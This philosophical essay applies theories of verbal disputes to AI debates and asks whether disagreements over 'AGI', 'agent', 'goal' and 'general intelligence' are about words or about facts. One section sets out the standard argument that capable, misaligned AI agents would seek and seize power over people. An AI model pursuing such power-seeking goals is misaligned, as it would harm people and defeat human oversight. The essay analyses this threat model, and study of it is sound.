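# Verbal disputes over AGI, agency and goals in arguments about AI risk

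## What makes a dispute verbal, and how can one tell?

A verbal dispute is an apparent disagreement about the world that arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means. Philosophers have long accused one another of having such disputes over free will, knowledge and even which physical objects exist. The same accusation can be made in the argument about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, because people on all sides use words that have no agreed definition, such as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), "superintelligence", "agent" and "goal". To judge whether the accusation is fair, we need to know what a verbal dispute is and how to recognise one. Philosophers have worked on both questions, and their standard example is a dispute about a squirrel.

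In the lecture *What Pragmatism Means* (1907), William James describes a dispute among campers. A squirrel clings to a tree trunk while a man walks round the tree to try to see it, but the squirrel moves just as fast and always keeps the trunk between them. The man goes round the tree, but the campers disagreed about whether he also goes round the squirrel. James answered that it depends on what one means by "going round". If it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south, west and north again, he does. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it, to its left and in front again, he does not, since the squirrel's belly faces him the whole time. Most of the campers accepted this, but one or two of the more heated ones called it a "shuffling evasion" and said that they had meant plain English "round".

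James drew a general rule from the story, that a dispute is idle if no practical difference would follow from one side's being right. This rule is too broad to be a test for verbal disputes. Two people could disagree about whether the first 10^100 digits of pi contain an odd or an even number of odd digits. Normally nothing practical would follow either way, yet they would be disagreeing about pi, not about a word. David Chalmers gives this example in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), which later writers on the subject routinely build on or criticize.

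### Chalmers's definition

On Chalmers's definition, a dispute over a sentence S is verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of an expression T in S, and their dispute over S arises wholly because of that disagreement. In the squirrel case, S is "The man goes round the squirrel" and T is "goes round". The campers agree about where the man and the squirrel were at each moment. Some accept S and others reject it only because they disagree about what "goes round" means.

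People can agree about what a word means and still disagree about which things it applies to. Two people who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer may mean the same thing by "murderer". Similarly, when one person applies "AGI" to a system and another refuses to, they may mean the same thing by "AGI" but disagree about what the system can do.

Chalmers uses "in virtue of" to mean a kind of explanation stronger than mere causation. If a quarrel about a word made two people enemies, and they then contradicted each other about everything else out of enmity, the quarrel would have caused the later disagreements, but those disagreements would not be verbal. As a rough check, one can ask whether the parties would agree about S if they came to agree on what T means and were reasonable. Chalmers does not offer this check as a definition, and it can give the wrong result. For example,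 settling the word might improve both people's moods so much that one gives way on a matter of fact.

On a simpler account, a dispute over a sentence S is verbal when S expresses one proposition, p, for one party and a different proposition, q, for the other; the first party asserts p, the second denies q, and both accept that p is true and q is false. The campers' dispute seems to fit. One group asserts that the man passed through all the compass points around the squirrel, the other denies that he passed from its front to its back, and both groups accept that he did the first but not the second.

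But suppose that every camper defers to English speakers at large about what "go round" means, as most people do with the names of trees or diseases, so that each of them means by it whatever the community means. Suppose too that the community has a single meaning for the phrase, say the compass-point one. Then all the campers express the same proposition when they utter the sentence, and the half who deny it are wrong. Since there is only one proposition, the two-propositions account implies that the dispute is not verbal. Yet the campers still agree about every movement of the man and the squirrel, and a good enough dictionary would settle the matter. They disagree about the squirrel because some of them have a false belief about what "go round" means.

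Chalmers calls disputes that fit the two-propositions account narrowly verbal, and the larger class, which the definition above covers, broadly verbal. Deference can make a dispute broadly verbal without making it narrowly verbal, and so can careless thinking. Suppose Sue has made a false statement that she believed. One person denies that she lied. Another says she did, because he carelessly assumes that any false statement is a lie, but he would retract this if he thought it over. The two may well share a concept of lying, and they agree about what Sue said, what she believed and how bad it was. An opponent could still insist that such a dispute concerns the nature of lying, or of going round, and so isn't verbal in any sense. In *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, a revised version of the paper, Chalmers offers to call these "schmerbal disputes" instead, since the word "verbal"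 makes no substantive difference to his argument.

Nor is a verbal dispute always a waste of time. New York taxes sandwiches at nearly 9 per cent, and the state's tax bulletin lists burritos among them, an example that Alexander Kocurek, in *Verbal Disagreement and Semantic Plans*, uses to make the point. A café owner and a tax inspector who agree about everything that goes into a burrito can have a verbal dispute with money riding on it. A merely verbal dispute is one in which nothing of importance depends on how anyone uses the word. The campers had one of those; the café owner does not. (Sometimes people argue over a word in order to change how others use it, which philosophers call metalinguistic negotiation.)

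### Partly verbal disputes and verbal agreement

Few real disputes are purely verbal, as the one about the squirrel is. In a partly verbal dispute, the disagreement comes partly from different meanings and partly from different beliefs about the world. Kocurek gives the example of two invented speakers, Yahya and Nadia, who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union added to its definition of "planet" the condition that the object has cleared its orbital neighbourhood, meaning that it is much larger than anything else in its orbit. Nadia uses the word with this condition and believes that Pluto fails it. Yahya uses the word without the condition, and also believes, wrongly, that Pluto meets it. The table shows whether "Pluto is a planet" is true for each combination of meaning and belief.

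| | If Pluto has cleared its orbit (Yahya's belief) | If Pluto has not (Nadia's belief) |
|---|---|---|
| "Planet" without the condition (Yahya's meaning) | true | true |
| "Planet" with the condition (Nadia's meaning) | true | false |

If Nadia adopts Yahya's meaning, she agrees with him at once, because Pluto's neighbours are irrelevant on that meaning. If Yahya adopts Nadia's meaning, they still disagree about whether Pluto has cleared its orbit. In a wholly verbal dispute either change would end the disagreement, and in a wholly factual one neither would. In a partly verbal dispute like this one, the choice of meaning determines whether the factual disagreement shows.

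Different meanings can also hide a disagreement. Koch (2025), in *Merely verbal agreement, speaker-meaning, and defective context*, imagines two prime ministers discussing political developments in a third country. One approves of the developments and says they demand "a strong signal", meaning economic benefits. The other, assuming they both disapprove, agrees, but means sanctions. This is verbal agreement, in which people accept the same sentence but mean different things by it. Koch thinks philosophers have neglected it, and that it gets in the way of joint action because people who believe they agree then act on different understandings. It is also harder to notice than a verbal dispute, because people who seem to agree have no quarrel to make them ask what the other meant.

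Whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it. The campers' dispute over "The man goes round the squirrel" is verbal because they agree about how the squirrel moved. Two other people might agree that the man went round some small animal, in whatever sense, but disagree about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse. Their dispute over the same sentence would be about the animal. For this reason Chalmers holds that one cannot speak of a "verbal question" apart from the parties and their background beliefs. So nobody can show once and for all that the debate about AGI is verbal, only that it is verbal between particular people, given their other beliefs.

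### The method of elimination

One way to find out whether a dispute is verbal would be to ask each side for a definition and compare the two. Often there is nothing to compare. Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, maintains that the whale is a fish while granting the naturalist Linnaeus that it has lungs and warm blood. The two need differ only over the word "fish", and neither need have a definition of it to offer. Chalmers therefore recommends a test that does not rely on definitions, the method of elimination:

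1. Bar the contested word, along with its undisputed synonyms and cognates.
2. Using only the words that remain, look for a sentence over which the parties still disagree. The new disagreement must not itself be verbal, and it must be part of the original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, or at least there is a substantive dispute close by, and the parties can turn to that. If there is none, the dispute was wholly verbal, unless the barred word was so basic that no other words could do its work.

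If the two people who disagree about Simpson stop using the word "murderer", they will still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife. But suppose two astronomers know Pluto's size, orbit and neighbours equally well and disagree about whether it is a planet. They may have nothing left to disagree about once they stop using the word "planet".

On Chalmers's working definition, one disagreement is part of another if settling the smaller one, in either direction, would lead reasonable parties to settle the larger one in the same direction. If the astronomers stopped using the word "planet", they might find that they disagree about whether scientists should respect tradition. Settling that could well end the dispute about Pluto, but only by settling how to use "planet". Chalmers excludes disagreements that matter only in this indirect way, since otherwise nearly every verbal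 dispute would appear to have something substantive in it.

The residual disagreement is whatever the parties still disagree about after barring the word. If they find none, the dispute dissolves. If they find one on a different question, the dispute is relocated, and they can argue about that question instead of the word. If the sentence stating the new question also contains an unclear word, they bar that word and repeat the process.

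The method is a heuristic, because it takes judgement to say whether any remaining disagreement is itself verbal. A remaining disagreement that both parties recognise is strong evidence that the original dispute was substantive. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that the dispute was merely verbal, because the parties may not have looked for long enough.

Chalmers regards disputes of the form "What is X?", which are common in philosophy, as especially likely to be verbal. In a special form of the method for these disputes, called the subscript gambit, the parties replace the word X with two new terms, one for each side's answer. In the standard example, about free will, one philosopher holds that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another holds that it is the ability to ultimately originate one's choices. They call these abilities freedom-1 and freedom-2, then ask whether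 they still disagree about anything.

The two sides may still disagree. One may think that moral responsibility requires freedom-2, while the other thinks that freedom-1 is enough. They can then pursue this as a dispute about moral responsibility, watching for signs that "responsible" needs subscripts as well. Or they may discover that they agree. Both may say that freedom-1 brings a limited sort of responsibility, that only freedom-2 could make anyone deserve punishment as retribution, and that freedom-2 would be more valuable, although freedom-1 is worth something. In that case they were arguing about the label "free will". Chalmers suggests that both things happen in the actual literature. P. F. Strawson and his son Galen Strawson may really disagree about responsibility, while J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom may differ mainly over the words "free will".

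### "But which one is really freedom?"

Someone who goes through all of this may still object that the two sides agree about every property of freedom-1 and freedom-2 but disagree about which of them is freedom. The heated campers in James's example had much the same complaint when they insisted on plain English "round" and no hairsplitting.

Chalmers replies by asking what the leftover disagreement could be about. It might be about how English speakers use the word "freedom", which linguists and sociologists can investigate, or about whether freedom-1 or freedom-2 better fits the concept people have in mind when they think about their choices, which psychologists can investigate. Once the parties agree on these things too, Chalmers can find no important question left. A critic may answer that a true belief about what freedom is has value for its own sake, like any other true belief. Chalmers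 grants that someone could value this belief in addition to knowing all about freedom-1, freedom-2 and the word, but finds the attitude "fetishistic".

Two examples support the reply. If someone offers a prize that pays out only if the man goes round the squirrel, a good deal depends on the answer, but the judges could reach it just by finding out what "goes round" means. A dispute about the exact position of a single particle would normally be pointless too, but it would matter if the path of an asteroid heading for the Earth depended on that position. Studying how people use words would not settle the dispute about the particle.

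The reply is convincing as long as the parties agree about everything else, including the value of freedom-1 and freedom-2. But a person who protests that freedom-1 "isn't really freedom" may mean that it lacks something worth caring about. In that case the parties still disagree about the value of freedom-1, and the person should state that disagreement more clearly.

The test has an exception for very basic words. In a language whose only predicate is "tall", two speakers may have a substantive disagreement about someone's height, but they cannot state it if that word is barred. English has many more words, but Chalmers thinks that a few of them raise the same problem. A Kantian and a consequentialist disagree about when an act is right. If "right" is barred, they will turn to "ought". If every moral word is barred, they may agree on all the remaining descriptions of an act while still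 disagreeing about whether it is right. Two people who agree about a mouse's brain and behaviour may likewise be unable to restate a disagreement about whether the mouse is conscious. In such cases, being unable to restate the dispute does not show that it is verbal. A substantive dispute that nobody can restate in more basic terms is a bedrock dispute. Chalmers warns that people can rarely claim to have one. If two people agreed on every other fact about an object and disagreed only on whether it was a car, nobody would think that their dispute was bedrock.

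Chalmers's definition works best if verbal disputes come from a clash between speakers' beliefs, perhaps unspoken ones, about what their words mean. Kocurek instead understands verbal disagreement as a clash between people's plans for using words. Suppose that Yahya and Nadia are gods who know every physical fact about Pluto and every fact about how English speakers use "planet". Yahya can still maintain that Pluto is a planet, and Nadia can still deny it. They have no conflicting beliefs, even about what the word means in English, but they have adopted incompatible plans for using it.

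This matters when people defer to experts. Two people who both plan to use "planet" as the astronomers do, but have different beliefs about what the astronomers decided, share a plan and disagree about a fact. For Chalmers, their dispute about Pluto is verbal. Kocurek sets out one version of the plan account on which it is verbal and another on which it is factual, and sees no need to choose. Koch raises a related worry about Chalmers's definition, which is that people can agree on what a phrase standardly means and still misunderstand each other because one of them thinks a less usual sense is under discussion. The method of elimination still works fairly well, because taking the word away is a good way to find out what else the parties disagree about, whether they have clashing beliefs about the word or clashing plans for it.

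### The argument for catastrophe

To use the method on disputes about AI one needs the sentences in which the contested words occur. Many people who fear a catastrophe rely on some version of a single argument. *Why They Disagree* reconstructs the reasoning of public speakers on AI risk; in it, *Why They Disagree* (2025), 14 chains of reasoning from 12 speakers follow this pattern, against 6 chains from 4 speakers for the shorter argument that a wide gap in intelligence would make AI uncontrollable. Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), lays the argument out in six premises, and Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, in three main steps. In five, it goes roughly as follows:

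1. People will build AI systems that are far more capable than humans, because doing so will become feasible and there will be strong incentives to do it.
2. Some of these systems will be agents: they will pursue goals in the world.
3. Some of their goals will conflict with what people want, because it is much harder to build a system with the right goals than one that merely looks good enough to deploy.
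4. Power is useful for achieving almost any goal, so these systems will have reason to gain power over people, and some will try.
5. Being so capable, they will succeed, and humanity will permanently lose control of its future, which would be a catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent when first making the report public in April 2021, and had raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent by May 2022.

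The first contested word is "capable" in premise 1, where other writers use "AGI", "superintelligence" or "superhuman AI". Carlsmith's phrase is "relevantly powerful and agentic". Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that each of Carlsmith's premises is conditional on the ones before it, so the meaning of this phrase determines which systems all the later premises are about.

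The term "agent" enters by premise 2 at the latest. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses it, "very roughly", for AI systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that act in the ways they believe will best achieve those goals. Tarsney thinks a language model on its own is not much of an agent in this sense. But a larger system built around one can behave like an agent when a user supplies an objective, the model draws up a plan, and the system carries out the plan and revises it as results come in.

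The argument introduces "goal" along with "agent" and uses it through to the conclusion. Grace observes that "goal-directedness" is vague, and that the kind commercial pressure favours may not be the kind that implies a drive to control everything. An argument equivocates if a word changes meaning between its steps. Each premise may then be true in some sense of the word, even though no single sense makes them all true.

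Most writers introduce the word "misaligned" in premise 3, and Thorstad collects several meanings for it. Some authors apply it to goals that are undesirable from a human point of view. Carlsmith applies it to unintended behaviour that comes from problems with a system's objectives. The word also doesn't indicate degree. On the first meaning, a system that cared only slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. Tarsney gives the usual reason for doubting that intelligence would prevent misalignment, which is the orthogonality thesis. Roughly, this thesis holds that being very good at working out means to ends does not guarantee having any particular ends.

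The phrase "have reason to" in premise 4 is ambiguous. Thorstad separates two claims that writers often conflate under the name "instrumental convergence". The first is that certain things, such as power, would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Someone who accepts premise 4 may have either claim in mind, or both.

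Tarsney lists three ways premise 5 could come true. The loss of human power might itself be the catastrophe, the systems might use their power for ends that are disastrous for people, or they might wipe people out or enslave them while gaining that power. Here, "capable" has to mean able to win a contest against people who resist. A machine could be far more capable than humans at most paid work, which is one thing people mean by premise 1, without necessarily being able to win such a contest.

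## Do people who disagree about AGI disagree about the machines?

In September 2026 several prominent people disagreed in public about whether AGI had arrived. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had just released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived." Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted by the consultancy Forrester in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*).

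They could all look up the same test results. They may have drawn different conclusions about what Astra can do, or they may have agreed about that but meant different things by "AGI".

### What the two sides said

Brockman's claim was vaguer than the headlines about it. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler 2026) quotes him at the same briefing calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft and was now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

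Huang had already declared AGI once that year. TechSpot notes that he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw the first time and Astra the second. Fortune (2026) reports that Marcus asked whether Huang, whose company sells the chips that such models run on, had a financial incentive to make the claim. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by researchers at the AGI Society, found that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, a test or a threshold for AGI.

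The people who denied the claim were not all denying the same thing. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published on the day of the launch, Marcus (2026) accepted that the model was probably a genuine advance, but he questioned how robust its abilities were and expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, seems to have applied a stricter standard. He told Information Age (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026) that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities, and he was confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't.

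Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the same magazine that she did not believe Astra was AGI, because no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge it by. But without a stable definition, it is as hard to establish that Astra is not AGI as that it is, so her reason supports giving no verdict.

### The evidence they shared

Astra's results were very uneven. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, up from 83.0 for its previous model. On AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work, Astra scored 41.4 per cent, more than double the previous model's 18.1, but it still failed most of the test. Someone who thinks of general intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems can cite the FrontierMath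 score as evidence that Astra has it, while someone who thinks of it as the ability to do a job can cite the AutomationBench score as evidence that it doesn't.

The same announcement poses a problem for anyone who says that AGI arrived with Astra. On the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines many benchmarks, Astra scored 61.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. If overall ability is the criterion, either Fable 5.1 was also AGI or Astra was not.

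A better reason for singling out Astra is its result on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules, and even the aim, by trying things. People can solve all of the games. Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the set-up. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation behind the benchmark explains that it ran the model in two "harnesses", meaning the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves:

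- In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. It scored 62.7 per cent at its highest reasoning setting and 17.5 per cent at the "low" setting.
- In the second harness, Astra also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condensed long sessions so that the model could go on using earlier work. It scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent at every setting.

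The Next Web ran the story as *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. A good part of this apparently factual dispute over Astra's ability is verbal. If one person says that Astra "really" scored 99.9 per cent and another says that it "really" scored 62.7, they can drop the word "really" and agree about what happened in both set-ups. They may still disagree about which set-up is more informative. ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, which also allows a fair comparison between companies. But a business that buys Astra will normally use it with OpenAI's own software, so the higher score seems more relevant for predicting what the business will get.

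It also wasn't clear which machine the claim was about. "AGI is here" could be true of OpenAI's internal systems but false of the model it released. Within days of the claim, OpenAI proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proposed proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with the combined achievements of several systems.

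The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects, and a system's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent and Astra about 21 per cent.

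### What would count as AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" dates from around the start of this century. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it to a group of researchers who wanted a title for a book about machines with broad abilities, at a time when people called even spam filters "artificial intelligence". The Chinese business site Huxiu reports this in *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), and adds that a physicist, Mark Gubrud, had used the phrase in 1997 but few people noticed. Neither man's use of the term came with a test for deciding which machines qualify.

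Since then people have proposed many tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts the best-known definitions by what each counts as achieving AGI, and argues that they measure different quantities rather than giving rival estimates of the same one. Four of these definitions matter here.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as an autonomous system, or several, that can "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition suits the many people who care about AGI because of its effect on jobs. But a machine that doesn't match workers' minds might still displace them because it is cheap. The charter also gives no method for counting "most" work and no limit on supervision.

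Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" rates AI systems separately on breadth and skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but does little else, while a chatbot may be mediocre at many tasks. The paper classes the chatbots of 2023 as already "Emerging AGI", the lowest level. The next level, "Competent AGI", requires a system to do at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of tasks, and is closer to what most people have meant by AGI.

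Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors based their definition of AGI on the psychology of human intelligence. Under this definition, an AGI must match a well-educated adult in each of ten broad abilities, including reasoning, knowledge and memory, so extensive knowledge can't make up for a poor memory. The systems they tested in 2025 did well on tasks that relied on knowledge but very badly at storing new long-term memories.

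François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, measures how efficiently a system learns. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Astra did well on one measure of this efficiency. In the second harness, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels it played, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI because the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike much of the world.

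"Efficiently" is ambiguous too. Astra needed few actions, but its 99.9 per cent run cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, is concerned with efficient use of data. He tells Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet first. Someone who says that Astra learns more efficiently than people and someone who says that it learns far less efficiently may both be right, if they mean different kinds of efficiency.

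At the end of 2024, Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet about ten specific tasks, which let them avoid a general definition. They treat success at eight of the tasks as strong evidence of general intelligence. The tasks include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, making a Nobel-calibre discovery, and turning arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. On the day of Astra's launch, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of the ten. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is at least a step towards the task of converting proofs.

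At the other extreme, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI already existed, because language models could do many things nobody had trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas still holds this view and thinks many people who say "AGI" now mean something superhuman.

The table shows what follows for Astra on each of these definitions.

| Definition | What it measures | Is GPT-6 Astra AGI? |
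|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Open-ended range of tasks, at any level of skill | Yes, and so were the models of 2023 |
| DeepMind, "Emerging" level | Breadth, with a low level of skill | Yes |
| DeepMind, "Competent" level | Breadth, with the skill of a median skilled adult | Open: nobody has run a full enough set of tests |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Open, but the tests of paid work point to no |
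| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten human cognitive abilities, all at an educated adult's level | Open: the 2025 systems failed, most clearly on memory |
| Chollet | Efficiency in learning any human skill | Open: Astra passes the present test, which is too narrow to settle it |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight tasks out of a fixed ten | No |

An argument for AGI can also switch between definitions in the table without anyone noticing. Aguilera Briones examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. This claim uses the same standard of comparison as Hendrycks and colleagues, the well-educated adult, but it requires success only on "many" tasks, which the speaker can choose. The systems of 2024 and 2025 did not meet the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues. A defender of the claim can reply that it is strange to insist on long-term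 memory if a system already does most of what people pay an educated adult to do. That may be a good reply, but it is an argument for a different definition and adds no new information about the systems.

In another established sense of "general intelligence", the question about Astra has no answer. Psychologists use the phrase for the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in the benchmark scores of language models. For models released between March 2023 and March 2024, a single underlying factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in scores on four benchmarks. For models released from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to train models specially for reasoning, it accounted for 64 per cent. The second figure is based on four models, so it might not hold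 up. If it does, AI became less general in the psychologists' sense while becoming much more capable. The factor describes how scores vary across a group of models, so it makes no sense to ask whether any single model has reached it.

### Why the quarrel has grown

Twenty years ago these differences hardly mattered. No machine came close to satisfying any of the definitions, so people could agree that AGI did not exist without noticing that they meant different things by it. But AI systems have improved unevenly, and they have satisfied the weaker definitions years before the stronger ones. In the years between, people who agree about every test result will disagree about whether AGI exists. The choice of definition matters more as systems improve, until a system satisfies every definition.

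If people define AGI differently, they will keep arguing about whether it has arrived until a machine meets every definition. The dispute over Astra therefore shows only what we already knew, that Astra does not meet every definition in use. This counts against the Huxiu article's argument that the dispute proves AGI has not arrived, because nobody would argue about a machine that really was AGI.

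### Ruth and Omar

To find out whether a dispute about Astra is verbal, we need to know what the parties believe, and Brockman and Huang said too little for that. It is easier to start with two imaginary people. Ruth says that AGI is here and Omar says that it isn't. When pressed, they give different definitions, so they apply the subscript gambit:

- **AGI-1** is a system that does as well as an educated adult on a wide range of mental tasks that someone sets for it.
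- **AGI-2** is a system that could take over most jobs, with no more supervision than a competent person needs.

Suppose first that Ruth and Omar both think Astra is AGI-1 and not AGI-2. They have read the same scores and trust them equally, expect the first AGI-2 at about the same time, and have the same hopes and fears about it. Then they disagree only about the word "AGI". If they stopped using it, they couldn't find a sentence about Astra that one of them accepts and the other rejects. Omar may still have a complaint about language, that Ruth's use of "AGI" diminishes the word.

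The dispute might still do some harm before they notice this. Ruth could reason that people used to warn that AGI might cause a catastrophe, that AGI is now here, that no catastrophe has happened, and that the warnings were therefore exaggerated. This is an equivocation. The argument for catastrophe concerns systems capable enough to take power from people who resist, and being AGI-1 doesn't imply that. (Omar could make the opposite mistake, and feel safe because AGI-2 is not here, although a system might be able to do great damage without being able to hold down most jobs.)

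In another version of the case, Ruth and Omar still agree that Astra is AGI-1 and not AGI-2, but they disagree about why it falls short. Ruth thinks that Astra can already do most of the work and just needs someone to catch occasional slips. Omar thinks that the slips are the main problem. Huxiu reports that Astra can work on its own for about 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, but only for 70 minutes at 80 per cent.

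This drop is steeper than one might expect. If Astra were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of work, its chance of getting through t hours without a failure would be 0.5^(t/12), which stays above 80 per cent for nearly 4 hours. The reported figure is 70 minutes, less than a third of that. So small risks adding up over a long day can't fully explain the failures. Astra must fail at some fairly short tasks, although it completes some very long ones.

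Omar will say that nobody would hire an accountant like that. He might also cite a shop in San Francisco, described in the same Huxiu article, that an AI ran by itself. It fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in its first four months. Ruth might answer that one badly run shop proves little, and that a second model could check the first one's work cheaply. They are now disagreeing about reliability, specifically how much human checking a firm will need if it gives Astra a month of ordinary office work. They can discuss that without the word "AGI", and could find out by trying it.

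Or they might disagree about learning on the job. Astra invented a compact notation for the ARC-AGI-3 games as it played them, but according to Huxiu it discarded each notation after use, so nothing built up from one task to the next. Omar thinks this is what separates Astra from an employee, who is much more useful after a year than on the first day. Ruth thinks Astra does learn, because OpenAI has given it a way to keep notes during long programming sessions and to search its earlier work. Omar regards that as looking things up.

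The word "learning" may be causing the same trouble that "AGI" did. If they bar that word too, they can ask whether Astra, given six months of its own notes, would do a particular job better than a fresh copy without them, and whether it would improve as much as a new human employee does in six months. If they expect different results, they disagree about the machine. Otherwise, their dispute about "learning" was verbal too.

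Finally, they might agree about everything Astra can do today and disagree about the pace of progress. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in about thirteen months. Ruth takes this to mean that AGI-2 is perhaps a year or two away, and says "AGI is here" partly to make people take that seriously. Omar thinks that AI systems learned to do the easier freelance projects first, that the rest will take much longer, and that a good deal of paid work isn't like a freelance project. Although the sentence they were arguing over, "AGI is here", doesn't mention the future, this disagreement is far more important than the one about Astra for anyone who has to prepare for AGI-2.

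### What Brockman, Huang and Marcus disagreed about

The dispute between Brockman and Marcus was probably partly verbal. Both thought Astra a real advance and neither disputed its scores, but Marcus applied demanding standards and Brockman a vague one. Marcus also predicted that Astra would do badly on open-ended tasks outside the tests, whereas Brockman singled out its ability to get things done on a user's computer. If those remarks reflect different expectations, their remaining dispute is about reliability, as Ruth and Omar's was. Marcus himself treated it that way when he called robustness the key question.

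Marcus has not kept to a single definition either. He co-wrote the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, and Forrester complains that he then shifted the debate to his ten tasks, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. The complaint is partly fair, since few educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. So far the shift has made little difference, because Astra has not been shown to meet either standard. It would matter if a later model matched an educated adult in all of the definition's ten abilities but still failed the ten tasks.

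Huang's claim is harder to assess. The popularity of OpenClaw and the release of Astra are quite different grounds for saying that AGI has arrived, and Huang offered no definition that would connect them. We can't tell whether he believes anything about Astra that Marcus denies. The method of elimination requires both parties to be willing to say what they think without using the word "AGI", and Huang may not have been.

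### Is there such a thing as general intelligence?

The arrival dispute assumes that "general intelligence" is a sensible idea. In December 2025, Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks and was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and called the concept "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder sets out both men's arguments in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

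LeCun argues that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is not general. He thinks we feel general only because we don't notice what we can't do. He gives the example of chess, where playing well means searching through a huge number of continuations. The brain has too little memory and speed for that, so computers beat us easily. Computers also mastered calculus decades ago, but robots still can't do what any cat can. What a mind finds easy depends on what it is built for, and ours is built for a narrow range of things.

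Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with *universal* intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent. (The "no free lunch" theorem in machine learning says, roughly, that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem.) But he held that a system is general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thought human brains and today's large AI models both come close to this. Humans play chess imperfectly, but he was more impressed that a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess and aeroplanes.

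LeCun then wrote that the disagreement was "largely one of vocabulary". He objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". He granted that a trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper could in principle compute anything computable, but said that this would be hopelessly inefficient for most problems.

We can check this diagnosis by separating two senses of "general". A mind is general-1 if it does well at every possible kind of problem with limited time and memory, and general-2 if it could learn to solve any computable problem given unlimited time, memory and data. LeCun says that humans are not general-1, and Hassabis agrees, since he accepts that finite systems must specialise. Hassabis says that humans are general-2, or nearly so, and LeCun more or less agrees, provided they have unlimited pens and paper. So LeCun was largely right that their disagreement over whether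 human intelligence is general was about a word.

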